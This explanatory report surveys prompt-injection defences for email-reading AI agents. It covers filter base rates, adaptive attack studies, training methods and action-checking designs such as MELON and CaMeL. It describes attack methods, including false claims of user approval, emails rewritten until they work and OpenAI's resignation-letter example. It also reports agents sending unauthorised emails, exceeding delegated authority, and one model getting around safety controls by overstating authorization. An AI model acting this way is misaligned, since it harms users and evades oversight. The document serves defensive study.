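| Harmless emails flagged | 400 | 3,700 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 0.14% |

In general, if *s* is the share of all mail that is malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real is close to *sr*/*f*. Perfect recall would therefore less than triple Prompt Guard 2's share of 0.9%. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, so even if it caught all ten attacks, it would raise about 1,200 false alarms. For half of Prompt Guard 2's alarms to be real, it could flag only about one harmless email in 27,000, compared with one in 250 now.

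*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-tests detectors on the text that agents' tools return, therefore reports how many attacks each one catches when it flags 1% of harmless texts. At this company, 1% would still mean 1,000 false alarms a day. The researchers chose each cut-off using the same harmless texts they tested on. They acknowledge that this favors the detectors, since a company has to choose its cut-off in advance.

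False alarms also accumulate within a single task. If an agent reads 20 texts and the filter has an independent 0.4% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996²⁰, or about 8%. With a 3.7% false alarm rate, that chance rises to 53%.

A filter can be worth having even if fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, staff would spend about 13 hours a day on Prompt Guard 2's alarms, or three and a half hours for each attack caught. That time is worth spending if the attack would have cost $10,000. Switching to the probe would catch 1.6 more attacks a day, but each additional catch would take about 70 hours of checking.

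These sums hold only if staff recognise a real attack. Someone who has just dismissed 100 false alarms may not read the next email carefully, and could easily approve a believable HR request. If the company blocks flagged mail without checking it, 400 harmless emails a day never reach the agent. Shire and Kim point out that such a block is final, whereas a user can sometimes rephrase a request that a model has refused.

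### How common attacks are

The figure of ten attacks a day is an assumption. The best measurements so far come from the web, which is easier to search than private mail.

In a 2026 study, Google searched for well-known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to classify the matches, then checked the results by hand. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google doesn't give the totals. Most were crude, and the few that tried to steal data looked like experiments. The search had its own base-rate problem, since most of the initial matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

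For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the 27,860 matches. Fewer than half were real instructions to a machine, and these appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Many came from website owners trying to keep AI programs away from their content or to expose automated visitors, so the share of pages with criminal intent is lower.

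Both studies began with known phrases, so they would have missed nearly all injections written as ordinary business prose. The web is also a poor guide to email, because an attacker can pick a company and write to everyone in it. The web figure is still useful as one end of a range:

| Attacks per 100,000 emails | Real alarms, Prompt Guard 2 | Real alarms, Fomin's probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the web figure) | 0.08% | 0.01% |
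| 10 | 0.9% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 13% |

Almost all of the filter's alarms are false on a quiet day, but about half would be correct during a campaign that sent the company 1,000 malicious emails. The company could therefore watch for a sudden rise in alarms as well as checking each one.

### Filters against an attacker who adapts

The arithmetic so far treats recall as fixed, but an attacker can work to lower it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Four were filters: Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI, a similar model called PIGuard, and Google's commercial product Model Armor.

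The researchers used 80 attack scenarios from AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks that Han and colleagues also used. In each scenario, a program built around a language model wrote an attack, received the filter's score and the agent's response, and revised the text, up to 800 times. The table shows the results for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "fixed attack" is AgentDojo's standard template, and the median covers only the scenarios in which the attack eventually worked.

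| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through most of the adaptive attacker's attempts, though it still did better against them than the other three filters. It also cut the share of user tasks the agent completed by nearly half. Prompt Guard 2 interfered little with the agent's work but didn't protect it much.

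Many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful. One that got past ProtectAI presented deleting a file as routine record-keeping under company policy. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector can't flag such text out of context without also flagging a lot more text that is harmless.

The attacking program saw the filter's exact score after every attempt. Most criminals would lack this advantage, because a company's mail system doesn't send that score to strangers. But anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 or ProtectAI and get scores in private.

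Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, who beat every defence they faced. The success rates are harder to interpret, because attempts succeeded more often with Prompt Guard 2 than without it on five of six agent configurations. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the contestants, so the difference presumably reflects who took on each challenge and how much they had practised.

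### A competition built around an email assistant

LLMail, the set of emails Fomin used in his tests, comes from a larger contest that more closely resembles office work. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how 839 people made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. A contestant wrote an email, and the assistant's user then requested a summary of recent mail or asked a question about a project. The contestant won if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence failed to flag it, and the assistant sent a message the user hadn't asked for.

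Contestants knew which defence they faced and learned how far each attempt got, but they did not see the filter's score or the assistant's reply. The organisers tested three detectors. One was a text classifier that Microsoft uses in its products. Another, TaskTracker, is a probe that compares a language model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails. The third was a language model acting as a judge.

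Afterwards, the organisers ran each detector on all 25,323 first-round attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. The table also shows how contestants fared against each detector during the first round. The share of teams is for the last of the four levels, where teams had to steal a figure from another email and the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

| Detector | Attacks it missed | Teams that beat it | Average failed tries before a team's first success |
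|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | about 10,000 (39.6%) | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | about 6,000 (23.9%) | 44% | 159 |
| Judge | about 150 (0.6%) | 32% | 506 |

The judge missed only about one attack in 170 (0.6%), yet nearly a third of the teams that attacked it at that level eventually got past it. Recall measures how often the judge catches a single attempt, and these teams made hundreds. Many of the 25,323 attacks were also written to beat another defence, so the 0.6% figure understates how often the judge missed emails designed to fool it.

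This judge did far better than Fomin's, which caught between 7% and 46% of indirect attacks with prompts that a company could tolerate. One likely reason is that nobody in the competition asked the assistant to send anything, so any email that tried to make it act was suspicious. The HR manager asked her agent to do what each email needs, so a judge protecting it would not have that clue.

The competition also produced the best evidence for filters. In the first round, 19% of the 183,000 retrieved emails that a detector flagged made the assistant call its email tool, compared with only 4% of the about 180,000 that went undetected. Wording that got past the detectors tended to be worse at controlling the assistant. Of the roughly 24,000 emails that produced exactly the message the attacker wanted, the detectors caught 88%, even though some of the other 12% had faced a defence with no detector.

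### Why a yes-or-no answer helps the attacker

A filter that passes or blocks each message also tells an attacker which version to keep. If a message fails, he can change it and try again, and if it passes, he can reuse it. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of passing the filter and working on the agent. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the first round of the competition, about 0.8% of submissions succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 55% chance of at least one success. In practice, people learn from their failures, and a few teams needed thousands of tries while others needed very few. Still, a filter that stops 99% of attempts can fail against an attacker who loses nothing by trying again.

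A company can make trial and error harder for an attacker by quarantining flagged mail without notifying the sender and by blocking senders whose messages keep triggering the filter. These measures work only if someone notices the pattern, and a dozen failed attempts are easy to overlook among 400 false alarms a day. They also do not help against an attacker who has already practised in private.

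### Why a second filter adds less than it seems

Two filters that each miss 40% of attacks would together miss only 16% if their mistakes were unrelated, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second one adds nothing. The *LLMail-Inject* results show where real detectors fall between these extremes. The table compares the share of first-round attacks that each combination missed with the share it would have missed if the detectors' mistakes were unrelated. TaskTracker appears in two versions, built on Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4 models.

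| Combination | Missed if mistakes were unrelated | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier + TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3) + TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| All three | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| All three + judge | 0.007% | 0.2% |

The text classifier and the first probe work in different ways, and together they did almost as well as two filters with unrelated mistakes would. The two probes' misses overlapped much more. If all four detectors had made unrelated mistakes, about two of the 25,323 attacks would have got past them all, but around 50 did.

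Stacking defences still helped. On the level where teams had to steal a figure, 17% of them beat the full set of defences, compared with 32% for the judge alone. In the second round, which lasted five weeks and used stronger versions, nobody beat the full set when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed several things at once for that round, so they can't tell which change mattered. Nasr and colleagues, however, report that their attacks got through even combined filters, though their attacking program could see the filters' scores.

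On 1,000 real Enron emails, the text classifier raised no false alarms, the two probes flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and the judge flagged 5.0%. Together they flagged 10%, which would be 10,000 harmless emails a day at the company with 100,000 emails a day. The text classifier's true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, since a filter with that rate has about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 1,000 harmless emails. At that rate it would raise 300 false alarms a day at the same company.

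For contextually plausible injections, the overlap could be much larger than in the table. If the email doesn't show whether the manager approved, five filters given only that email all lack that fact. A second filter would help more if it received different information, such as the user's request.

### What filters are still good for

Most attackers are less persistent than the contestants, and many reuse other people's attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected on the web. They searched for known phrases, which exaggerates the repetition, but a fast classifier can still remove that kind of attack in bulk and leave fewer for slower checks. Nasr and colleagues defeated all four filters but still call them "a useful—but limited—component of a broader defense strategy".

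Alarms also leave a record. In October 2025, Microsoft described a feature of its Defender security software that logs injections detected in Copilot sessions and links each one to the file it came from. An investigator can then find out who else opened the file. The same search works for email, where one correct alarm could help the security team find 50 copies of a message that other employees' agents haven't read yet.

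Instead of blocking every email it flags, the company could also let the agent read a flagged email but require the user's approval before the agent sends anything out during that task. A false alarm would then mean the user has to answer one question rather than lose a message, so the company could set a lower cut-off and catch more attacks.

### Where the companies and the UK government stand

None of the organisations below claims that filtering is enough, but they give it very different weight.

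OpenAI is more sceptical of filtering than the other companies. It argues in a March 2026 post that defence "cannot rely only on filtering inputs" and that designers should assume some attacks will succeed and should limit the damage they can do.

Microsoft relies on filters more heavily, though always as one layer of defense. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists the company's Prompt Shields classifier alongside fixed rules that block known ways of leaking data. Microsoft's developer guidance also warns that traditional input validation is insufficient. Even so, *MC1422060* (Microsoft, 2026), a July notice to customers, announced that Defender would scan incoming email for prompt injections by default and quarantine those it identified with high confidence. Microsoft revised the timetable on 2 September.

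Quarantining only high-confidence detections makes sense given the base rates, since it keeps false alarms down. But an email like EchoLeak, which got past Microsoft's earlier classifiers, could probably still reach the inbox if it scored low.

In its 2026 web study, Google emphasises making its models harder to manipulate, testing them with its own attackers and paying outsiders who find flaws. The study doesn't discuss input filters for Google's own assistants, although the company sells a filter, Model Armor, to other companies. *The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that filters are useful but limited. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, with Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini as one of the lead authors, but its conclusion isn't official policy at any of the three companies.

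The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) goes further than the companies. In a December 2025 post for the NCSC, David C argues for reducing both the risk and the impact of an attack. According to The Record, he wrote that the remaining risk "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance". SecurityBrief UK reports that the centre also urged caution about claims that filters or specialised tools can stop prompt injection altogether. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C's advice that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

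Microsoft now offers customers a limited version of that choice. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a setting that stops Copilot from processing any email sent from outside the company. An outside attacker can't get past it by rewording his email, because the rule depends on where the message came from. But the setting also keeps Copilot from processing mail from honest outsiders, such as the job applicants who send an HR manager much of her mail.

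## How well agents themselves resist

If the filter passes the fake compliance email, the HR manager's agent reads it next. Unlike the filter, the agent has her request and can search her other mail. Whether it uses that advantage depends largely on its training.

### Rewarding the better of two answers

One kind of training uses pairs of answers. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document in which someone has planted an unrelated instruction. One answer summarises the document, and the other obeys the planted instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model that researchers trained to resist prompt injection, learned this way, through a method called direct preference optimisation. Let *g* be the number of times more likely the good answer has become since training began, and *h* the same for the bad answer.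 The loss is

loss = −log σ(*β* log(*g*/*h*))

Here σ is the function that probes use to produce their scores, and *β* is a constant that the trainers choose. With *β* set to 1, the loss starts at 0.69, when *g* and *h* are both 1. If the good answer becomes twice as likely and the bad answer becomes half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

As with classifiers, what the model learns depends on its training examples. If the planted instructions are never related to the user's task, the model can do well by ignoring whatever looks out of place, but the fake compliance request looks normal in an HR inbox.

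Ranking instructions by source, which OpenAI also trains its models to do, has a different gap. The ranking decides which instruction wins when an email conflicts with what the user wants. But an email saying that the manager has already approved a records check claims to report what she wants, so it presents no conflict. If the agent believes this, it can apply the ranking perfectly and still send the records.

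### OpenAI's automated attacker

Trainers also need attacks that the current model falls for. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company finds them for Atlas, its web browser, which has an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI built an attacker from a language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior leads to success. The process runs as follows:

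1. The attacker drafts an injection and submits it to a simulator.
2. The simulator works out how the Atlas agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning strengthens the strategies that worked.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that the current one fails to resist. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

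In OpenAI's published example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox, and the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email, treats it as authoritative, and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. Some of the attacks OpenAI found unfolded over tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies it had not seen from its human testers or in outside reports. By 22 December 2025, all Atlas users had a version of the agent trained against recently found attacks.

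OpenAI's attacker can see all of the agent's reasoning, whereas Radware could see only the part that Deep Research displayed. That access should help OpenAI find some attacks before criminals do. But the post doesn't give a success rate before or after the new training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The resignation letter is also an easy case to learn from, because the user plainly didn't want it. But whether to send a routine confirmation to a supplier depends on what the user delegated. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore propose training agents on pairs of situations that look the same but differ in what the user has authorised.

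### When training made an agent worse

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested agents on the paired business emails that defeated Meta's classifiers. They compared the 70-billion-parameter versions of SecAlign and Llama 3.3, the model SecAlign was built from. The table shows how often each agent sent a reply.

| What the user asked for | Email | Llama 3.3 | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
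| A summary | False claim of permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies | False claim of permission | 97.7% | 99.8% |

A perfect agent would score 0% in the first two rows and close to 100% in the last two. SecAlign sent far more unauthorised replies than the model it was meant to improve on. The false claims added only three or four percentage points for either model. Most of the unauthorised replies would have been sent without them, because both agents treated a request for a summary as permission to write to people.

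Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer two tentative explanations. SecAlign may have learned to suppress only its responses to typical injection wording. Or it may have been trained on the assumption that an agent should never act on outside content, whereas the agent in this test was free to act when appropriate. Either could explain why the training didn't help, but neither clearly explains why SecAlign replied so much more often.

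They then gave both models 4,300 attacks from the LLMail-Inject competition, embedded in harmless emails, and told them to summarise the emails and raise an alert about anything suspicious. Neither model sent any emails. Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't report how often the models flagged harmless emails, so Llama's rate could be higher partly because it raises alerts more readily in general.

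A company that had tested the agents with only the competition emails would have seen neither send an unauthorised message and wrongly concluded that both were safe.

### Emails revised until one works

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, did much better at first. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian picked 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorised any replies, and Sonnet sent a reply in only one (0.67%) when given the original emails with false claims.

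A second copy of Sonnet then rewrote the emails. It made three separate runs at each scenario, writing up to 15 versions per run, while another model judged each failed version and suggested changes. At least one version worked in 145 of the 150 scenarios (96.7%). The agent's most common mistake was to treat a claim about the user's wishes as the user's own words.

The attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so persistence explains less of its success than the study's design suggests. Blocking every sender after one failed attempt would not have stopped most of these attacks. The attacker had read the agent's standing instructions, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had told it which kinds of claim to prefer.

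The emails also worked on models the attacker had never practised on. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian sent the best ones unchanged to three other agents, the emails succeeded 92.6% of the time on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model a company uses, or have access to it, to prepare an email that will probably work.

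In another experiment, the attacker was supposed to persuade the agent without inventing permission, for example by arguing that a delay would harm the user. This rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. It worked in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2, but the attacker sometimes broke this rule by claiming that the user had agreed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as only a rough indication.

Two features of these tests made the attacks easier. The agent's standing instructions told it to send emails directly, without asking the user first, whereas OpenAI designs the Atlas agent to request confirmation before certain actions, including sending an email. The attacker also only had to get the agent to send a reply, and an agent may well be more likely to refuse a request for personnel files. The 96.7% therefore measures how often an agent working alone misjudged a fairly minor action, and the rate for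 data theft could be lower.

### Learning the limits of a task

Agents can exceed their authority even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Suppose the HR manager tells her agent to handle whatever the recruitment team needs for interviews. Her instruction clearly covers booking a room. She never told the agent not to send a recruiter the salary records of current staff, but doing so would exceed its authority.

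Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 300 scenarios like this in email, coding, project management and finance. In each, the user delegates a type of task to the agent, and someone later asks for something outside it. In 129, the request was for a serious action, such as destroying data, impersonating someone or sending information out. The agent received the request either straight after the delegation or after handling one to ten legitimate requests from the same person. The table shows how often it carried out the request it should have refused.

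| Model | No earlier requests | After legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The earlier requests gave the agents examples of what the user wanted. These examples cut Sonnet's errors by about three quarters, but GPT-5.4's by only a third and Gemini's by a quarter. The agents still carried out at least 93% of legitimate requests, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to act.

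This supports letting an agent keep a record of past work, since an agent that starts each session afresh is always in the first column. But an attacker who gets a few harmless requests into the record early on could lead the agent to believe she has more authority than she does, and then ask for more. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise this risk but don't test it.

### Two requests in one thread

The example of the colleague who asks the agent to log a ticket and also confirm a deal with a supplier comes from another of their experiments. Each of its 100 email threads combines an internal job that the user has authorised with a message to an outsider that she hasn't. Again, nobody lies, and the agent has to work out from the email addresses who belongs to the company.

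GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. All three nearly always completed the authorised job, and those that wrote to the outsider apparently treated permission for that job as permission to do so.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then added a sentence to the user's instructions that explicitly required her approval for any communication outside the organisation. The error rate fell sharply, to zero for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 and to 12% for GPT-5.2. The HR manager could write such a sentence herself, but it would be less convenient for her, since the agent would have to check with her before answering a job applicant.

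It is less clear how well such a boundary holds against an attacker who lies. In the tests with revised emails, the user had only asked for something that didn't involve sending mail, and had not forbidden sending it. If a rule requires the manager's approval for outside messages, an honest agent knows what to check, but the rule also makes it obvious for an attacker to claim that she has already approved the message.

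### Results for newer models

Developers have since released stronger models. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, the successor to the model in these tests, improves on it "especially in prompt injection robustness". Other results come mainly from system cards, the documents in which developers publish their tests of a new model.

In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of prompt injection depended heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the model in a restricted coding environment failed all 200 times. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

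If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attackers' chance of succeeding at least once would have passed 90% within 12 tries. It was still below 80% after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

Later models did better, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The table includes the article's figures from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if it works within 15 attempts.

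| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
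| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is the clearest sign of progress because the test stayed the same. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also impressive, but the sample is too small to establish immunity. If attackers could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding no successful attacks.

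Fifteen attempts are also few for a determined attacker, and contestants in LLMail-Inject often made hundreds. If each attempt on Opus 5 had the same chance of working, a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts would rise to about 24% after 200. The real figure would be lower if every attempt fails in most scenarios, as seems to have happened in some scenarios with Opus 4.6. It would be higher if the attacker learned from each failure.

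Anthropic's autumn models continued the trend. Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 22 September 2026). But it refused malicious requests least often of the models in Anthropic's agent tests, so resisting a stranger's hidden instructions and refusing a harmful job are separate skills. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside the boundaries it is given, which is the skill the email threads tested.

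The gains now extend to cheap models, which companies may prefer for sorting large volumes of mail. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work. By 11 November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the system card for Anthropic's next top model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the Sol version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Indirect attacks, the kind an agent faces when it reads email, succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on the Terra version and 2.94% on the Luna version. Sol's indirect rate is roughly 75 times its direct rate, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the tests used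 different attacks. The figures also can't be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's, because the two companies ran different tests.

### Office prose in the newer tests

The largest public test of 2026 did involve repeated attempts. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, or nearly 600 per person. Every model failed to resist some of them. Contestants also had to keep the user from noticing, as ShadowLeak did. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) list emails and documents among the material that exposes agents to such attacks. Their team includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

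People who can write whatever they like will presumably try believable business requests, among other things, but none of the success rates for newer models covers such requests separately. TechRepublic describes the indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 as malicious instructions hidden in content, whereas an email that falsely reports the manager's approval need not contain any instruction to the agent.

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 96.7% for Sonnet 4.6 come from different models facing different attacks, so they don't contradict each other. We can't tell from these two numbers how much of the gap is due to better training. Some of it probably is, since GPT-5.4 resisted the revised emails better than GPT-5.2 did and made about half as many mistakes with the mixed threads. Running the revised emails against the newest models, with fresh revisions for each, would give a much better estimate.

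Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, provides one sign that the two kinds of resistance can move in opposite directions. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark for indirect injection. In a separate behavioral audit, however, the model accepted "unverifiable claims of authorization" somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic mentions this alongside the model's cooperation with human misuse, so the claims may have come from users rather than emails. In rare cases during internal use, Mythos 5.1 also got around safety controls with no attacker involved, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

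## Tying each action to what the user asked for

A defence can check what the agent is about to do instead of checking the email. It compares each proposed action with the user's request, which the attacker didn't write. Even if an email gets past the filter and misleads the agent, the resulting action may still be something the user plainly never asked for.

Weng and colleagues' example of an electricity bill with a false service charge is a good test of this idea. Suppose the user tells her agent, "pay my latest electricity bill", and the real bill and the false charge are $120 each. The agent should pay the electricity company once. A defence has to allow that payment and block payment of the false charge, although both payments use the same tool, are for the same amount and are based on the same document.

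### Allowing only the tools the task needs

ToolFilter limits the agent to a list of permitted tools, or allowlist, based on the user's request. It doesn't stop the false charge, because paying the real bill requires the same payment tool, but it does block attacks that need a tool not on the list. If the attacker's note told the agent to email the user's bank statements to a stranger, the agent would have no email tool, however convincing the note was.

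The allowlist also interferes with legitimate tasks. If a user tells her agent to do what Alice asked in her email, it's impossible to tell from that request alone which tools the agent will need. The allowlist may leave out a tool the task requires or, if it is made longer to avoid that, include one an attacker wants. On AgentLure, the test suite that Weng and colleagues built, ToolFilter cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 8.8%, but it also cut clean utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when not under attack, from 92.5% to 65.0%.

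Progent, a more flexible system, sets rules for tool access and can revise them while the agent works, but it has trouble when there are many tools to write rules for. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on tasks with an average of 33 tools, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo, and found a sharp drop in what the agent could do.

### Comparing each action with the goal

Task Shield checks whether an action serves the user's request, rather than which tool it uses. A language model extracts the user's instructions, then scores whether each new instruction or proposed tool call contributes to them. If the user asked the agent to pay a bill, Task Shield would stop it from deleting a file, even if it had permission to delete files, because the deletion wouldn't help pay the bill.

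The false charge is harder to catch because a service charge sounds like part of an electricity bill and the checker has no record of what the company normally charges. It could easily approve the second payment. *The Task Shield* (2024) acknowledges that the defence may work less well with weaker language models and that an adaptive attacker could target the checking model.

*MELON* (2025) describes a test that doesn't require anyone to judge purpose. It runs the agent twice:

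1. In the normal run, the agent has the user's request and everything it has read, and proposes a tool call *c*.
2. In the masked run, the same model has the same documents, but a neutral task that should need no tools replaces the user's request.
3. Software saves every tool call *h* that the masked run produces.
4. If *c* is similar enough to any saved call, so that sim(*c*, *h*) > *θ* for a chosen threshold *θ*, MELON treats *c* as an attack.

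The masked run has no instruction to pay a bill. If the agent still proposes sending $120 to the second account, the attacker's note must have caused that, so MELON should catch the false charge.

However, a genuine bill is also a request for money, so the masked run may propose paying the electricity company. If it does, MELON will block the payment the user wanted. An attacker could also replace the company's account number with his own and leave out the note. The masked run might then propose no payment, while the normal run sends the $120 to the attacker's account.

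MELON had the lowest attack success rate of any defence on AgentLure, 1.6%, but it blocked at least one action in 35% of tasks without an attack.

### Fixing the plan before reading the bill

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, keeps the bill away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to split the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the process has five steps:

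1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. For the electricity bill, the program would find the latest bill, extract the amount and the account number, and make one payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the bill and returns the two values.
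4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

The program contains one payment, and text in the bill cannot add another. The false charge therefore fails even if the quarantined model treats everything in the note as true.

The attacker can still try to change the values. If he replaces the account number, the program runs as planned and the outcome depends on the policy. A policy that accepts any account number found in a bill allows the theft. Accepting only payees the user has already saved prevents it, but also blocks the first payment to a new supplier. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) makes the same point about checks on the names and order of tool calls, since an expected payment can still go to the wrong account. Checks on actions also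 don't catch false answers. In another example from the paper, an injection makes the agent report a $500 invoice as $50 without taking any improper action.

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is, and only people allowed to read both items may read it. For example, if the HR manager and the finance team may read a salary file, and the manager and a recruiter may read an interview note, only the manager may read a summary of both.

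With suitable labels and policies, this would have stopped ShadowLeak. The employee's home address would carry a list of permitted readers, and a server outside the company wouldn't be on it. The software would block the agent from sending the address there, even for a supposed compliance check.

In a simple version of this method, everything the model writes after reading one untrusted email counts as untrusted too, so the policy may block it from doing anything important. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, and the model sees only the variable's name. If the model needs a fact from the text, it can use a quarantined model to extract it in a fixed format. Neither a yes-or-no answer nor an account-number field has room for an attacker's instructions, but the account-number field can still contain the attacker's account number.

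In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack when suitable policies were switched on. Without those policies, attacks worked against every design tested, including FIDES. The hiding and labelling provide the information for a decision, but a company still has to write the policies that use it.

With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. With the policies off, the extra machinery reduced the agent's utility by 6.3%.

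### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

A planner can predict the steps for paying a bill without knowing the amount. It can't predict the steps for completing today's tasks in a to-do app, an example from Costa and colleagues, because no single sequence of actions works for every possible list. The same is true of the HR manager's request to do what each email needs.

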